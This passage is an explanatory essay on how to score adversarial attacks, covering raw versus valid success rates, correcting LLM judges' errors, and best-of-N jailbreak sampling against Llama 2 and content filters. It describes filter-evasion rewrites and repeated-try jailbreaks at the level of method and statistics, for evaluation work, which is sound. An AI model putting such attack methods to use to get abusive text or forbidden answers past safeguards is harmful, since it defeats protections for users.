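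A measured loss in usefulness therefore applies only to the model, attack and task tested. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing the particular combination before assuming that an attack will make the answers less useful. An average over many attacks is a poor substitute because it can hide one that gets past the safeguards and leaves the answers almost as useful as before.

The size of the loss is also a poor measure of how good the answers still are. If an attack leaves a weak model's accuracy at 50 per cent but cuts a stronger model's by a fifth, from 90 per cent to 72 per cent, the attacker would prefer the stronger model despite the larger loss.

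Suppose an attack gets 600 answers from 1,000 requests, as in the example at the start, and the model would normally answer 90 per cent of such requests correctly. With a loss of 33.1 per cent, about 361 of the answers are correct, for a valid success rate of 36 per cent. If the company switches to a model that loses only 7.7 per cent, about 498 are correct, and the valid success rate rises to 50 per cent. The raw success rate is still 60 per cent, because the safeguards stop as many requests as before. Even if the new model's normal accuracy is no better, a test of the old model would understate what an attacker can obtain.

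## Scoring attacks that destroy their own content

After a judge has sorted an attack's successes into intact and destroyed ones, the tester still has to decide how to score the destroyed ones. In the invented filter example, an attacker rewrote 900 abusive posts and 540 of the new versions passed. Suppose a judge reads those 540 and finds that 300 are still abusive, 150 are too garbled to understand, and 90 are readable but harmless. The filter was right to let those 90 through.

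### Three ways to count

The tester can count all 540 posts as successes, drop the 240 destroyed posts from both the numerator and the denominator, or keep them in the denominator as failed attacks.

| Treatment | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every post that passed | 540 ÷ 900 | 60% | How often did the attack change the filter's decision? |
| Drop destroyed posts | 300 ÷ 660 | 45.5% | How often did the attack work when it left the post intact? |
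| Keep destroyed posts as failures | 300 ÷ 900 | 33.3% | How often did the attacker get readable abuse past the filter? |

The raw success rate of 60 per cent is useful to an engineer who wants to know how easily the filter's output changes. The valid success rate for an attacker who wants people to read the abuse is 33.3 per cent.

The 45.5 per cent is harder to use because it leaves out 240 attempts that gained the attacker nothing, which makes attacking look more rewarding than it was. It also depends on the attack having left all 360 blocked posts intact, which nobody has checked. If 60 of those are unreadable too, dropping every destroyed post gives 300 ÷ 600, or 50 per cent. Counting destroyed posts as failures avoids this problem, because a blocked post is a failed attack whatever its condition, so the judge only has to read the posts that passed.

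Dropping destroyed texts can also hide the fact that an attack destroys nearly everything, as the earlier example of static images showed. BAE, one of the five word-swapping attacks that Zhou and colleagues compared, had a valid success rate of only 11.7 per cent, although just 0.4 per cent of its attempts failed to fool the classifier. If a tester drops the destroyed texts, BAE's rate becomes 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 0.4), or about 97 per cent. The same calculation gives 69 per cent for A2T, which had the highest valid rate of the five. Dropping the destroyed texts puts all five attacks back in the order of their raw rates.

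Some inputs should not be counted, because they never contained harmful content for an attack to preserve. Testers should remove them before the attack runs. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 supposedly forbidden requests for testing chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten in the political activities category and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of all 160 requests succeeded without any attack.

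### The same choice for images

Bartoldson and colleagues faced this choice with the 727 invalid images among the 2,629, out of 10,000, that their classifier mislabelled.

| Treatment | Calculation | Error rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every mislabelled image | 2,629 ÷ 10,000 | 26.29% | 73.71% |
| Drop invalid images | 1,902 ÷ 9,273 | 20.51% | 79.49% |
| Keep invalid images, but not as errors | 1,902 ÷ 10,000 | 19.02% | 80.98% |

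They dropped the invalid images, which is easier to defend when measuring a classifier's accuracy than when measuring an attacker's success rate. An attacker who ruins an image has failed, but that does not mean the classifier labelled the image correctly. The 80.98 per cent figure includes 727 correct labels that the classifier never produced.

The last two rows differ by 1.5 percentage points because only 7.3 per cent of the images were invalid. In the filter example, the attack destroyed 26.7 per cent of the posts, and the gap between the same two treatments is 12 points.

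These error rates also include images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, which made up 6.32 per cent of the set. The usual formula leaves those out and gives a raw success rate of (93.68 − 73.71) ÷ 93.68, or 21.3 per cent. To turn that into a valid success rate, a tester would need to know how many of the 727 invalid images the classifier had mislabelled before the attack.

### Multiplying the raw rate by the surviving share

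The valid success rate is the product of two simpler figures:

**valid success rate = raw success rate × share of successes that keep their content**

For the posts, this is (540 ÷ 900) × (300 ÷ 540) = 300 ÷ 900. The success rate and the semantics preservation rate that Ling and colleagues report for malware can be multiplied in the same way, and Herel and colleagues calculated in this way their "real" success rates for texts.

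When people read only a random sample of the successes, they can only estimate the share that survives. If they read 100 of the 540 posts and find 56 intact, the estimated valid rate is 33.6 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 28 to 39 per cent. To halve that range, they would need to read roughly four times as many posts.

### Why filtering afterwards flatters the defence

So far the judge has read the posts only after the attack finished. Suppose the attacker tried up to 50 rewrites of each post and stopped at the first one that passed the filter. For one post, the seventh rewrite scrambled every word and passed, so the search ended. The eighth might have misspelt a single insult and passed too. The tester can't learn from the unreadable result whether a readable rewrite would have passed, because the search didn't require rewrites to be readable.

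If the tester records that post as a failed attack, the filter gets credit for stopping an attack that nobody tried. For any fixed set of permitted changes, three rates must come in this order:

**rate after filtering ≤ best possible rate with content kept ≤ best possible raw rate**

The left-hand inequality holds because each intact success shows that a content-preserving attack exists for that input, and the search may have missed others. The right-hand inequality holds because every content-preserving success is also a raw success. If the search found a way past the filter whenever one existed, the figure a defender needs is between 33.3 and 60 per cent.

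Filtering afterwards could also reward the wrong defence. Suppose two filters are equally easy to pass with intact posts, but one is also easy to pass with gibberish. A search against that filter will often stop at gibberish, so the attack's valid success rate will be lower and the filter will look safer.

The remedy is to put the content test inside the search, so that the attack keeps going until it finds a version that passes both the filter and the test. In the formula for worst-case error, the maximum then covers only the versions that keep their content:

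**content-preserving error = average over inputs x of [ max over x′ within the budget that keep the content of 1{f(x′) ≠ c(x)} ]**

Bartoldson and colleagues call for a similar attack, one that produces only images that still fit their original labels. The corrected accuracy of 79.49 per cent doesn't replace such an attack, because some of the 727 invalid images may have had a valid version within the budget that would also have fooled the classifier.

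The tester would run the new search on the 240 destroyed posts. If it finds intact versions of 120 of them that pass the filter, the valid success rate rises from 300 to 420 out of 900, or 46.7 per cent. The 360 blocked posts need another search only if the original search might have missed a version that passes.

Herel and colleagues measured the effect of such a change by running TextFooler with USE as the meaning check inside its search, then again with their own encoder, which distinguishes opposites better.

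| Texts | Raw rate with USE | Valid rate with USE | Raw rate with the new encoder | Valid rate with the new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

On all four collections, the better check lowered the raw rate and raised the valid rate. For the film reviews, the new search found usable attacks on about 200 more of the 1,000 sentences. A tester who only filtered the USE search's results would have recorded those sentences as resistant.

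People still have to read a sample of the new results, because even with the better encoder, about 31 per cent of the attacks counted as successes on film reviews failed the human check.

### When the raw rate is an upper bound

A test's raw rate can't be lower than its valid rate, because the valid successes are a subset of the raw ones. The raw rate is an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve only if the search finds a wrong answer whenever one exists within the budget, and the budget covers everything a real attacker could do.

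A weak search violates the first condition. Herel and colleagues also ran TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, on the film-review sentences. With USE as its meaning check, it succeeded on 0.3 per cent of them. With the new encoder, the raw rate was 12.6 per cent and the valid rate 11.8 per cent, so 0.3 per cent was not the upper limit. The strict rules and poor check had together rejected rewrites that human readers would have accepted.

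Gilmer and colleagues changed the backgrounds of handwritten digits. These changes broke the second condition because they exceeded the defence's budget but left the digits readable. Testing within the budget would have produced a much lower raw rate.

When the raw rate is high but the valid rate is low, evaluators should run a new search that includes the content test. When the raw rate is low, they should try a stronger attack before concluding that the classifier is safe.

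### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The calculations for the posts have assumed that the judge is always right. A real judge sometimes rejects an intact post or accepts a destroyed one. Its hit rate is the share of truly intact posts that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of destroyed posts that it accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the average effect on a measured success rate when each input gets one try:

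**measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)**

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. The judge's hit rate is therefore 0.76 and its false-positive rate 0.16 on the first system, against 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge is wrong equally often on both, but on the second system more of its mistakes are failed attacks counted as successes. A reader who saw only the measured rates would think the second system less safe.

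This can happen with real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often mistook an unusual style of safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful answers, a mistake they seldom made with other models. Attacks can differ in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that adding strings of nonsense to a request may provoke more of the rambling, invented answers that judges wrongly accept.

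If the tester knows the judge's two error rates, the formula can be turned round:

**true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-positive rate)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing, meaning its hit rate is above its false-positive rate.

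Suppose the judge who found 300 intact posts among the 540 has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. The measured share of intact posts is 0.556, so the true share is (0.556 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.508, which is about 274 posts. The judge would correctly accept about 247 of those and wrongly accept about 53 of the other 266, for a total of 300. The correction lowers the valid success rate from 33.3 to about 30.5 per cent.

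This judge overstates the share of posts left intact when the true share is below two-thirds and understates it when the true share is higher. Attacks that destroy the most posts therefore gain the most from its errors. If an attack destroyed every post, the judge would still label 20 per cent of them intact.

### What the correction needs

Estimating the two error rates requires human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a calibration set for this, a collection of examples that both people and the judge have labelled. It also gives a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test.

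Suppose the calibration set has 100 intact posts, of which the judge accepts 90, and 100 destroyed ones, of which it accepts 20. By their formula, the 95 per cent interval for the intact share runs from about 41 to 60 per cent. With the raw rate held at 60 per cent, the valid success rate could be anywhere from 25 to 36 per cent, so the single figure of 30.5 per cent is much less exact than it looks.

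If the people who labelled those 200 posts had instead read 200 of the 540, they would have estimated the intact share to within about 7 percentage points, compared with about 9 using the judge and the correction. For a test of this size, reading a sample is better than using a judge. A corrected judge becomes worthwhile when it is accurate and there are far more outputs than people can read. Lee and colleagues tried seven language-model judges on a collection of chatbot comparisons and found none accurate enough to beat human reading alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier collection.

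The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration set and in the test. The proportion of intact posts does not need to match. But the error rates may differ if the tester measures them on ordinary abusive posts and then uses the judge on scrambled ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this for language models under attack by comparing four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, which came from four models and five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly labelled 45 per cent of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58 per cent of another's.

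That result probably exaggerates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because the researchers only had people label answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already called harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is still good evidence that a judge's accuracy on one set of answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. Agreement among several judges is a poor substitute for human labels, since the judges in the coin-flip study were almost unanimous on some requests where people disagreed with them.

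*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that people also accept. For the posts, the precision is 247 ÷ 300, or 82 per cent, and the corrected count is 247. This removes the false positives but doesn't restore the 27 intact posts that the judge missed, so the result is too low. Precision also depends on how many posts are intact. If only 54 of the 540 were intact, the same judge would accept about 146 posts and be right about 49 of them, a precision of 33 per cent. A tester therefore can't use the precision measured on one attack to correct the success rate of another.

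The fuller correction divides by the difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable when that difference is small. A change of one percentage point in the measured share moves the estimate by 1.4 points when the rates are 0.9 and 0.2, but by ten points when they are 0.6 and 0.5.

A measured rate of zero can also mislead. If a judge never accepts a destroyed post and finds no intact ones, the formula returns zero whether the judge normally recognizes nine intact posts in ten or one in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check automated transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0 per cent puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the cases.

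### One try and many tries

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" is usually a share of goals, though the name suggests a share of attempts. Each of the 900 posts is a goal, and an attacker may make one attempt at it or a thousand, so a tester can raise the rate by allowing more attempts.

They give an example from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking one of Meta's Llama 2 models. One method collected 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and used the answer that a scoring program ranked highest. Its success rate was 89 per cent. The other method produced only one final answer per request, and its success rate was 31 per cent. These rates don't show which method is better, because one method had far more chances to succeed. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success each time, the chance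 of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent the 160 unaltered requests from the Chu collection to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that makes the answers vary widely. At least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but repetition did nearly as well as the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting the best of many tries also report the result of the same number of unaltered tries.

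More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, just as a long search gives a similarity model more chances to be wrong. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and its errors are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of accepting at least one of ten failed answers to a request. With several tries per request, the correction formula would fail if the tester used error rates measured on single answers. It works for the 540 posts because the judge read only one final version of each.

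In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this seems to have changed the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions, had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the correction for precision. The study recommends collecting several accepted answers for each request rather than stopping at the first, which may well be a false positive.

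### Faults and breaches

A company that runs a filter usually logs the attacks that got past it, and has to decide how to classify those that destroyed their own content. It helps to separate breaches, in which the attacker gets what they wanted, from faults, in which the classifier does something an engineer should look at. The 300 intact posts are breaches, but the destroyed ones are better logged as faults unless the attacker wanted destruction.

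If the company logs all 540 as breaches, it will overstate how much abuse reached its users and may spend money on the wrong defence. If it deletes the 240 destroyed cases, it loses evidence about the filter. The 150 unreadable posts show that the filter passes text even when there is no good reason to treat it as harmless. A real attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness with smaller changes that keep the insult readable. The filter could perhaps hold unreadable posts for a moderator.

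The 90 harmless posts need a separate label, because the filter classified them correctly. They should be logged only as unfinished tests, since the search stopped before checking whether an abusive version would also pass. They should not go back into the filter's training data under the original label "abusive", which would teach the filter to block harmless posts. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks used to train robust image classifiers can also produce pictures that no longer fit their labels.

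Their 727 invalid images divide in much the same way as the posts. There may be nothing to fix for the deceptive images, since most people agreed with the classifier. Labeling an ambiguous image confidently is a fault if the classifier could have abstained, but a classifier that has to choose one of ten classes has no right answer.

If the attacker's aim is destruction, as with the knocked-over stop sign, the destroyed cases are breaches. Someone who wants to fill a forum with rubbish gains from the 150 unreadable posts as well as the 300 abusive ones, so their success rate is 450 ÷ 900, or 50 per cent. For someone who only wants to prove that rewritten posts can get through, all 540 count.

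### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Readers usually can't fix this unless the researchers kept detailed records of each attempt. If a report gives counts as well as percentages, readers can apply whichever of the three treatments suits their question. The table shows what to include, with entries for the invented filter.

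| What to report | Entry for the filter | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 540 of 900 (60%) | to see how often the filter's decision changed |
| Valid success rate | 300 of 900 as judged (33.3%); about 274 after correction (30.5%, interval 25–36%) | to see what the attacker gained |
| Destroyed cases by type | 150 unreadable and 90 harmless, before correction; content not tested during the search | to rescore the attack for another aim and decide whether to run a new search |
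| Judge error | hit rate 0.9 and false-positive rate 0.2, from 200 posts that people labelled | to correct the valid rate and judge how certain it is |
| Number of tries | up to 50 rewrites per post, stopping at the first that passed | to compare the attack only with others that had as many tries |
| Attacker's aim | people can read the abuse in the post | to know what counts as destroyed |
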